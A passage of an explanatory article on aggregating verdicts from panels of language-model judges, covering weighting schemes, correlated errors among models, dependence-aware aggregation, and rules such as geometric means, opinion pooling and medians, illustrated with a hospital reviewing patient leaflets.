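If judge k's noise level σₖ is small, its preferences respond sharply to differences in quality. If σₖ is large, they stay close to 50–50. The program finds the qualities and noise levels that best fit all the comparisons, again without human labels. With eight small models judging summaries of news articles, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for the same method with equal noise levels and 0.452 for simple averaging. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the weighting mainly kept weaker judges from lowering the panel's correlation.

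The method rewards low noise, which on the summaries correlated more strongly with a judge's consistency (0.90) than with its agreement with humans (0.72). Consistency here means how rarely a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always preferred longer summaries would be perfectly consistent and could earn a large weight. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement doesn't show that the judges' shared biases are gone.

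A program can also learn weights from a target that someone supplies. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges for different qualities, such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. The target was a language model's ratings of 2,000 answers, given while playing one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A small neural network that combined the judges' scores explained 57.8% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average. Stretching and shifting the plain average to fit the personas' scale raised its figure to 54.4%, so more than half of the gain did not require unequal weights.

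The harmlessness judge contributed very little to the learned score, possibly because few of the answers were harmful, so its scores rarely helped to predict a rating. A hospital that learned weights for approving leaflets from its past drafts could nearly ignore safety in the same way if most of those drafts had been safe.

### When equal weights do as well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that adding up standardised measures with equal weights often predicts new cases about as well as using weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

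Equal weights can be nearly as good as the best weights. Suppose two judges give numerical scores with independent errors, and the error variance (the average squared error) is 1 for the first judge and 1.5 for the second. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so they are 0.6 and 0.4, and they give the combined score an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is 4% higher. If the operator estimates the weights from a small sample and reverses them by mistake, the variance is 0.70, which is 17% higher than with the best weights.

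Ahn calculates how much data learned weights need to be more accurate than a plain average. The plain average falls short of the best possible accuracy by a fixed amount, Δ, however many items there are. Learned weights fall short by about κ/N, where N is the number of items and κ depends on how hard the judges' characteristics are to estimate. Learned weights are therefore more accurate on average once N exceeds κ/Δ. With made-up values of κ = 4 and Δ = 0.02, the threshold would be 200 items. If the judges are almost equally reliable, Δ is tiny and the operator may never collect enough items.

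Equal weights do badly when the judges differ a lot, as in the five-judge example. Ahn's method agreed with human ratings better than the plain average did on three benchmarks, even with small samples. An operator with a few dozen labelled items might therefore do best to remove judges whose accuracy is clearly close to chance and weight the rest equally.

### Weights for perspectives

The log-odds formula assumes that all the judges are trying to answer the same question, whereas the hospital's judges answer different ones.

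Suppose the hospital tests each judge on its own question anyway and sets the weights from the results. The legal judge agrees with the hospital's lawyers on 95% of leaflets, and the clarity judge agrees with test readers on 80%. Their log-odds weights would be 2.94 and 1.39, so legal compliance would count more than twice as much as clarity only because clarity is harder to judge. If the hospital then bought a clarity judge that was right 95% of the time, the weight of clarity would more than double, even though the hospital's priorities hadn't changed. Safety is just as important when the safety judge is inaccurate, so the inaccuracy is a reason to find a better judge.

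Weights fitted to past approvals reproduce the priorities of whoever made those decisions, including any that the hospital would now reject. Equal weights are also a choice, and their effect depends on how the hospital divides its concerns among the judges. If one of four equally weighted judges scores accuracy, accuracy gets a quarter of the total weight. If the hospital replaces that judge with one for doses and one for side effects, accuracy gets two fifths.

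Somebody therefore has to choose the weights, and this is easier to do by considering trade-offs than percentages. Under the hospital's weights, a gain of 0.05 in clarity makes up for a loss of 0.10 in safety, because 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.15 × 0.10. The people responsible for patients can say whether they accept that. If they would want a gain of at least 0.20 in clarity to make up for the same loss, safety needs twice the weight of clarity instead of half. Even if a judge has a large weight, its low score may not be enough to reject a leaflet, because that also depends on the threshold.

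### Rewarding agreement

Some schemes give more weight to judges that agree with the others, so nobody has to choose the weights. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, apply this to moral theories. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to act as five judges, one each for consequentialist, duty-based, virtue, care and social-justice ethics. Each judge divides a total belief of 1 among the possible actions, and the combined beliefs are the rewards used to train a software agent in two simple games. In one, a robot fetches milk while soothing crying babies and trying not to wake sleeping ones. In the other, a car avoids collisions and rescues grandmothers stranded in traffic.

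The scheme first measures how far each judge's beliefs are from those of every other judge, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs. A judge's weight is inversely proportional to its average divergence from the others, with an adjustment that favours judges that spread their belief more widely. The program then averages the beliefs using these weights and combines the average with itself four times using Dempster's rule, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. When all beliefs concern single actions, this means raising each action's average to the fifth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

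Suppose there are two actions, and four judges give the first a belief of 0.8 while the fifth gives it 0.2. The four have zero divergence from each other and divergence D from the fifth, so their average divergence is D/4 and the fifth judge's is D. Weights are inversely proportional to average divergence, so each of the four gets 4/17 and the fifth gets 1/17, or about 6% instead of an equal share of 20%. The weighted average for the first action is 0.76, compared with a plain average of 0.68. Raising both actions' weighted averages to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the first action 0.997.

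The patient-safety judge loses most of its weight because it disagrees with the others. If leaflet B's scores are treated as beliefs in approval, the same calculation gives this judge a weight of 10%, compared with 25% under equal weighting, and gives the leaflet a combined score of 0.99. The hospital includes a safety judge to object when the others find no problem, but this scheme reduces its weight in those cases.

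Dubey and colleagues took the method from sensor fusion, where it makes more sense. If four thermometers in a room show 20 degrees and a fifth shows 45, the fifth is probably broken. Moral theories don't measure a common quantity, so a theory that differs from four others may be working as intended. In the two games, the scheme mostly met the secondary goals better than a majority vote, the maximum or a plain average, but not the goal of avoiding lane changes. The designers of the games chose those goals, however, so the results can't show that the discounted theories were mistaken.

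*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives less weight to outlying models. Several language models scored the moral acceptability of 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit under five moral theories, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method adapts Dawid–Skene to such scores. It assumes that each case is either acceptable or not, and alternates between estimating the probability that it is acceptable and estimating each model's typical scores for both kinds of case. A model has more influence if its scores separate the two kinds clearly and vary little within each. Yuan and colleagues then retrained the model that agreed least with the consensus, Llama 2 13B, to bring it closer. Its F1 score for agreement on duty-based ethics rose from 38 to 59.

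They defend this by saying that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, so they aim for coherence instead of correctness. They also added a worthless judge, a fake model that scored each case 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain average, the combined verdicts followed the fake model more closely than they followed any real model, because its extreme scores had the largest spread. Under their method, the fake model had little effect. When they used four Llama models that agreed poorly, retraining did not make the outlier agree with the others, which they take as evidence that the method doesn't create a false consensus.

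This is a good defence against random judges, and a single objection reduces a model's influence only slightly because that influence depends on its record over thousands of cases. But a model that consistently applies a minority view also has a record of disagreement, so distance from the consensus alone can't separate plausible alternative views from poor performance, as Yuan and colleagues want to do. The consensus also depends on which models are on the panel. After they added a fifth model, the same kind of retraining raised Llama 2 13B's agreement on duty-based ethics by only 6 points, compared with 21 before.

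A hospital can guard against a broken safety judge without relying on agreement between judges. It can plant dangerous errors in some leaflets, check whether the judge scores those leaflets low and sound ones high, and fix the judge's weight before any new leaflet arrives. A judge that passes this test keeps its full weight even when it is the only one to give a leaflet a low score.

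## When the judges make the same mistakes

Log-odds weights are optimal only if the judges' errors are independent. If every judge approves a leaflet with the wrong dose, the weighted vote will approve it too, whatever positive weights are used. How much a panel improves on a single judge therefore depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same items.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. If an odd number k of judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is:

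P = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, added up over every j above k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k judges are right. P rises towards 1 as the panel grows if p is above 1/2. If p is below 1/2, P falls towards 0, so adding judges makes the panel worse.

For three judges that are each right 70% of the time, the formula adds the probability that all three are right (0.343) to the probability that exactly two are right (0.441), which gives the 78% mentioned earlier. Five such judges reach 84%, nine reach 90% and 25 reach 98%.

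Suppose a fifth of the hospital's leaflets repeat outdated dosing advice that all nine judges learned in training, so all nine are wrong about them. On the other leaflets, each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. The majority is nearly always right about the ordinary leaflets and always wrong about the outdated ones, so its accuracy is about 80% instead of 90%, and a thousand such judges would do no better. Testing each judge separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would score 70% whether the judges shared these errors or erred independently.

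### The effective number of votes

To measure the overlap, write 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and 0 for each item that it gets right, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' lists. The share of judges that are wrong about an item is an average of k such numbers. If each has variance v, the variance of their average is:

(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

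effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. As k grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

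The last column uses the average correlation that Kohli measured among nine models. At that correlation, 91 more judges would add about a third of a vote.

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. In the dosing example, the errors have a correlation of 0.58, so by the formula nine judges amount to 1.6 effective votes. Yet the majority of those nine is right slightly more often than the majority of three independent judges.

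Pairwise correlations can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. When all the models get a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied on open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science. An operator with an answer key should therefore count directly how often all the judges are wrong at once.

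### Nine judges tested against independence

Kohli tested nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of 1,000 items, with 100 human labels per item, and on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

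To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each model chose each label for each correct label, separately for easy, medium and hard items. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote by drawing it at random from those rates, independently of the other votes.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
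| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first test, the panel scored 22 points below a simulation in which the judges' errors were independent, and did no better than its best member. All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Removing a single judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine cases.

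Accuracy-based weights and Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap. On MNLI, accuracy-based weights added 0.2 points and Dawid–Skene lost 1.3. Kohli also set the weights from the error correlations, which closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

Ambiguous items can't be the main explanation for the shared mistakes. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that pick the second have not clearly made a mistake. But the effective number of votes was only 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets with human labels.

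Judges may fail on the same items because those items are hard for everyone, even if the judges have no particular bias in common. Kohli's simulation allowed for this, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when it was divided more finely into ten levels. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. Across 27,842 items, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. After adjusting for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

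The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli and Zinner define difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, while Zinner used an item-response model, which infers a question's difficulty from the AI models' answers. Under Zinner's method, a question that every AI model gets wrong counts as difficult even if people find it easy, so adjusting for difficulty can remove the errors that Kohli was trying to measure. The majority is still wrong on those questions, even if they are classed as difficult.

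### Choosing different models

The usual remedy is to use judges from different developers, as Verga and colleagues did. Kohli's panel included judges from different developers, but each of its three most correlated pairs combined models from two developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

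Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though somewhat more agreement than that is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The more troubling finding is that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers. An operator who replaces weak judges with strong ones therefore gets better votes, but each additional vote may add less new information.

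That can still be a good trade. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between those errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them, but a correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%. Choosing a less similar pair, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each judge's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%.

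Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

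Combining judges that are already good may improve accuracy only a little. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), 16 small models checked answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with the correct answers provided. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time, a difference well within sampling error. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time.

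Changing the prompt instead of the model didn't help much either. Laddha and colleagues tested six prompts that told judges to be strict, lenient, safety-minded and so on. The accuracy of one strong judge, Qwen3-14B, stayed within 0.08 points across all six, which suggests that it was making mostly the same mistakes. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 10 points when told to be lenient. A perspective prompt can change which criteria a judge emphasizes, but it's an unreliable way to get an independent judgment on a fact. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

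### When the judges discuss the item

Kohli's models are no longer current, and classifying sentences is much simpler than judging a long document. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The study used a panel of up to eight AI reviewers, each from a different model family, and compared the panel's work with the conferences' records at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision by an area chair, who oversees the reviewers.

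Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other. But the scores of all eight models together were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Even when Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews, they lacked 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

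The 2.4 to 3.0 figure counts human reviewers, who also share some errors, so it is not an effective number of votes in Kohli's sense. It also measures agreement with people, not a paper's true quality. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) notes that the main count of missed weaknesses gives no credit for problems that only the AI reviewers raised. A panel could miss many human objections and still contribute valid ones of its own.

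*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. The scores that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49, nearly the same as the average among the AI reviewers at Agents4Science. Human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14. The correlation between AI and human scores was just 0.15, so much of what the two models agreed on was something the humans did not see or did not care about. The models' higher agreement therefore may not mean that they were better at recognising quality.

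Discussion does not always correct shared errors, even though one reviewer can point out what another has missed. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the reviewers moved together through the replies, the discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings became more similar but did not match the human ratings any better.

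Wei and colleagues also had nine AI systems act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including more varied models, reminders about missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

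Discussion between judges can make their answers to yes-or-no questions less accurate. Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. The best debate between different models got 84.5% of verdicts right, 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that was right.

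### Correcting for the overlap

An operator who can't get better judges can try to model the shared errors and subtract them. CARE, a method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this for confounders, hidden influences that push several judges' scores in the same direction for reasons unrelated to quality. Kohli cites a reduction of up to 25% in aggregation error for CARE.

Suppose two judges score an item of quality q, and its length adds an undeserved bonus of z to the first score and 2z to the second. The scores are then q + z and q + 2z. Their average is q + 1.5z, which still favors long items, but doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives exactly q. This correction works only because the judges respond differently to length. If both gave q + z, every weighted average of their scores would also be q + z, and the bias would remain. The method also has to identify which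 hidden influence is quality and which is the confounder, and the scores alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use the pattern of agreement itself as evidence. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring magnetic particles tend to line up. Here, it gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together. Both tendencies may differ between sound and flawed items. Write Jᵢ = 1 if judge i votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The log-odds that the item is sound are then:

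b + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

The second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number cᵢⱼ is zero if judges i and j are equally inclined to vote together on sound and flawed items. If every cᵢⱼ is zero, the best rule is again a weighted vote, with a starting value b and weights aᵢ that account for the overlap. Otherwise the best rule can depend on which pairs of judges agree, and no weighted vote will reproduce it.

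Suppose sound and flawed leaflets are equally common, and two judges each approve 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. On sound leaflets, their errors are independent, so they both approve 64% and disagree on 32%. On flawed leaflets, both judges make mistakes because of the same features, so they both approve 18% and disagree on only 4%.

| Votes | Chance that the leaflet is sound | Chance if the operator assumes independence |
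|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 78% | 94% |
| One yes, one no | 89% | 50% |
| Both no | 5% | 6% |

A disagreement is stronger evidence that a leaflet is sound than two yes votes, because flawed leaflets almost never divide these judges. If the hospital wanted to be at least 85% sure that a leaflet is sound, it should approve the leaflets that divide the judges and check the ones that both approve. A weighted vote with positive weights can't do this, because two yes votes always score higher than one. The correlation on flawed leaflets is extreme here (0.875). With a weaker correlation, two yes votes would again be stronger evidence than a disagreement.

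Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six judges on three tasks. They fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the correct answers.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same pair effects for both kinds of item | Ising, separate pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
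| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are far larger than those in Kohli's tests, which included neither CARE nor the Ising method. Kohli argues that CARE must meet the same limit, because no weighting scheme can turn about 2.2 independent votes into three. That seems too strong as a claim about every possible rule, because the effective number of votes depends only on the average correlation between errors, while the Ising rule also uses information about when the judges agree.

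It's less clear that the Ising method would fix Kohli's panel. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it with majority votes, but in three of Kohli's four tests the best single judge beat every combination. The method also requires many more estimates, since nine judges form 36 pairs, each of which may behave differently on sound and flawed items. It also uses only the votes. If nine judges approve a dangerous leaflet just as they would a safe one, the method can assign lower confidence to all unanimous approvals, but it can't identify the dangerous leaflet.

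### What a unanimous verdict is evidence of

Judges are more likely to be right when they all agree. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label for 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But if the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%.

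The strength of the evidence from a unanimous approval depends mostly on how often the whole panel approves a flawed item. If nine independent judges each approve 30% of flawed leaflets, the probability that all nine approve the same flawed leaflet is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. But if 5% of flawed leaflets have a kind of flaw that none of the judges can recognise, the probability is at least 1 in 20. Adding a tenth judge with the same blind spot does not lower that minimum.

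A single model can also repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions by putting each question to a model 50 times. In one set of results, the answers were highly consistent for 77% of the science entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance. Ding concludes that consistency can indicate correctness under some conditions but can't serve as a confidence score on its own.

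Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The operator asks each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they have made the same error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent, as correct answers would be. In the paper's tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove this for at least 11%.

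Some flaws are hard for any judge to notice because they consist of missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

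The jump from 71 to 93 supports using panels. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 71.6% of planted errors caught by the best model to 83.3% caught by all the models together. Judges with correlated scores can still notice different faults, so an operator can catch more faults by collecting every objection instead of averaging the scores. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so it's unclear how many baseless objections someone would have to read. The pooled reviews in the study by Wei and colleagues missed a much larger share of the weaknesses, perhaps because the problems reviewers raise in real papers are less clear-cut than planted errors.

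Suppose one of the hospital's leaflets fails to mention that a drug is dangerous in combination with a common painkiller. Every sentence in it is true and clear, so the accuracy and clarity judges give it high scores. The safety judge could catch the omission, but only if its model has information about the interaction and checks for the warning. If the hospital runs all four judges on the same model, a gap in that model's knowledge affects all of them. Four high scores are evidence that the leaflet has no fault these judges can recognise, but very little evidence that it has no other faults.

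You can sometimes estimate how much a panel has missed from the overlap between its members' findings. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer does not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominates 30, the second alone nominates 30, and both nominate 6. If the first two reviewers choose independently, all three miss about 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. If the first two tend to overlook the same papers, the number is higher. In either case, the panel finds at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%.

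This estimate still assumes something about how the reviewers' choices are related. To confirm that the panel missed acceptable papers, someone has to read the ones it passed over. In the same example, experts who read a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated should expect to find at least 36 acceptable ones. The hospital could check for the opposite error by having a pharmacist read a random sample of the leaflets that all four judges approved, without seeing the judges' scores.

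## Averages, medians, minimums and other combining rules

The hospital's software takes a weighted average of the four scores, but it could combine them in other ways. The table shows the results of four rules for the three leaflets. All the rules except the minimum use the same weights as before.

| Combining rule | Leaflet A | Leaflet B | Leaflet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
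| Weighted geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Weighted median | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

At a threshold of 0.70, all four rules approve A and reject C. The mean and the median also approve B, while the geometric mean and the minimum reject it.

### The arithmetic mean

In the weighted arithmetic mean, S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, high scores offset low ones at a fixed rate. The same gain in clarity offsets a fall in safety from 0.90 to 0.80 or from 0.20 to 0.10. The mean also does not reflect how much the judges disagree, so four scores of 0.78 would give the same result as leaflet B's scores.

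The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was writing about a society and its members, but the argument also applies to a panel and its judges. It has three premises:

1. Each judge has a utility for every item and compares gambles between items by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.
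2. The panel as a whole does the same, with utilities of its own.
3. If every judge is indifferent between two gambles, so is the panel.

Harsanyi proved that the panel's utility must then be a weighted sum of the judges' utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the panel's utility depends only on the judges' utilities. If a coin toss decides between leaflets X and Y, each judge's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for X and Y, and the same holds for the panel. For other odds, the average is weighted by the probabilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always preserves these averages. The theorem does not determine the judges' weights.

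The main objection to using Harsanyi's theorem here is that it concerns utilities, and quality scores may not be utilities. Suppose a safety judge must choose between a leaflet that it scores 0.50 and a coin toss between leaflets that it scores 0.10 and 0.90. If its scores were utilities, it would be indifferent. But a cautious judge would prefer the 0.50 leaflet, and might consider the toss only as good as a leaflet scored 0.30. These choices fit a utility equal to the logarithm of the score, since log 0.30 is halfway between log 0.10 and log 0.90. For judges like this, the theorem supports adding the logarithms instead of the scores.

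### The geometric mean

Adding the weighted logarithms and converting the result back to the original scale gives the weighted geometric mean:

S = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Under this rule, halving the safety score lowers S by about 10%, whether the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.20 to 0.10. Losing a tenth of a point therefore lowers S more when the score is already low. A zero from any judge with a positive weight makes S zero. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high income would compensate less for poor health or schooling.

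The rule gives less protection than one might expect to a concern with a small weight. Leaflet B fails with a safety score of 0.10, but it would pass with 0.18. The rule also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Ratings of 1 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 have a geometric mean of 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same opinions would be 0 and 4, with a geometric mean of 0.

### When the scores are probabilities

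The two calibrated accuracy judges discussed earlier estimated the chance that a leaflet contains no factual error at 90% and 60%. Statisticians call combining such estimates opinion pooling, and Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed the methods in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). Linear pooling takes the mean, which is 75% with equal weights. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 9 and 1.5. The result is √(9 × 1.5) = 3.67, which corresponds to a probability of 79%.

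With linear pooling, the pooled probability that a leaflet is sound depends only on the judges' probabilities that it is sound. Suppose two judges each give a 60% probability that a leaflet is sound. One puts 30% on a minor error and 10% on a dangerous one, and the other does the reverse. Linear pooling gives 60%, but logarithmic pooling of all three outcomes gives 63%, which is higher than either judge's estimate.

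Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than averaging because it gives the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling. Suppose the leaflet with estimates of 90% and 60% fails a check that flawed leaflets fail ten times as often as sound ones. If each judge updates its own estimate, the two fall to 47% and 13%, with a mean of 30%. If the operator averages the estimates first and then updates the 75%, the result is 23%. Logarithmic pooling gives 27% in either order.

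Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), argue that linear pooling can be defended as a procedure but not as a way to make the best use of evidence. They recommend the geometric method if the judges have the same information, and multiplication if each has information of its own. If sound and flawed leaflets are equally common, multiplying the odds gives 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 93%. Judges that read the same leaflet and share training data rarely have enough separate information to justify that much confidence.

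Logarithmic pooling would not stop leaflet B. If B's four scores were probabilities that the leaflet is sound, the pooled probability would be 84%, which is higher than their mean. The method treats 0.95 as being as strong in favour as 0.05 is against, so the accuracy judge's high score raises the result considerably. The geometric mean of the scores does not treat high and low scores symmetrically in this way.

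A judge's rating may also not show how uncertain the judge was. Two judges may both answer 4 out of 5 when one is almost sure and the other gives substantial probability to 3 and 5. *JudgeMoE* (2026) pools the judges' full distributions before reducing them to one number. Under linear pooling with fixed weights, the pooled distribution has the same average as the judges' expected scores combined with those weights. But an operator who keeps the pooled distribution can see how much probability the panel puts on a very low rating.

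### The median

To find the weighted median, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds up the weights until they reach one half. For leaflet B, the scores are 0.10 (weight 0.15), 0.80 (0.20), 0.90 (0.30) and 0.95 (0.35). The running total reaches 0.65 at the third score, so the median is 0.90. The safety judge could have given any score from 0 to 0.90 without changing the result.

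When the hospital compares the weighted median with a threshold, it is in effect holding a weighted vote. The leaflet passes if the judges that scored it below the threshold hold less than half the weight, no matter how far below they scored it.

*Majority Judgment* (2010), by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, describes a voting system based on the median. Voters grade each candidate in words, such as "Excellent", "Good" or "Poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If candidates tie, the counters remove one median grade from each and compare again, until the medians differ. The system uses only the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide whether the step from "Poor" to "Good" equals the step from "Good" to "Excellent", though voters do have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

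When scores are combined by median, adding judges who prefer the leading item can make it lose its lead. Suppose three judges give leaflet X 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and all give leaflet Y 0.6. X has the higher median, 0.7 to 0.6. Two more judges then each give X 0.5 and Y 0.4. X's median falls to 0.5 while Y's stays at 0.6, so Y leads. This can't happen with an equally weighted average.

The median's main advantage is that it resists exaggerated scores. Suppose three judges' honest scores for a leaflet are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the third reports 1.0 instead, to pull the combined score toward 0.8, the mean rises from 0.63 to 0.70, which is enough for approval if the threshold is 0.70, but the median stays at 0.6.

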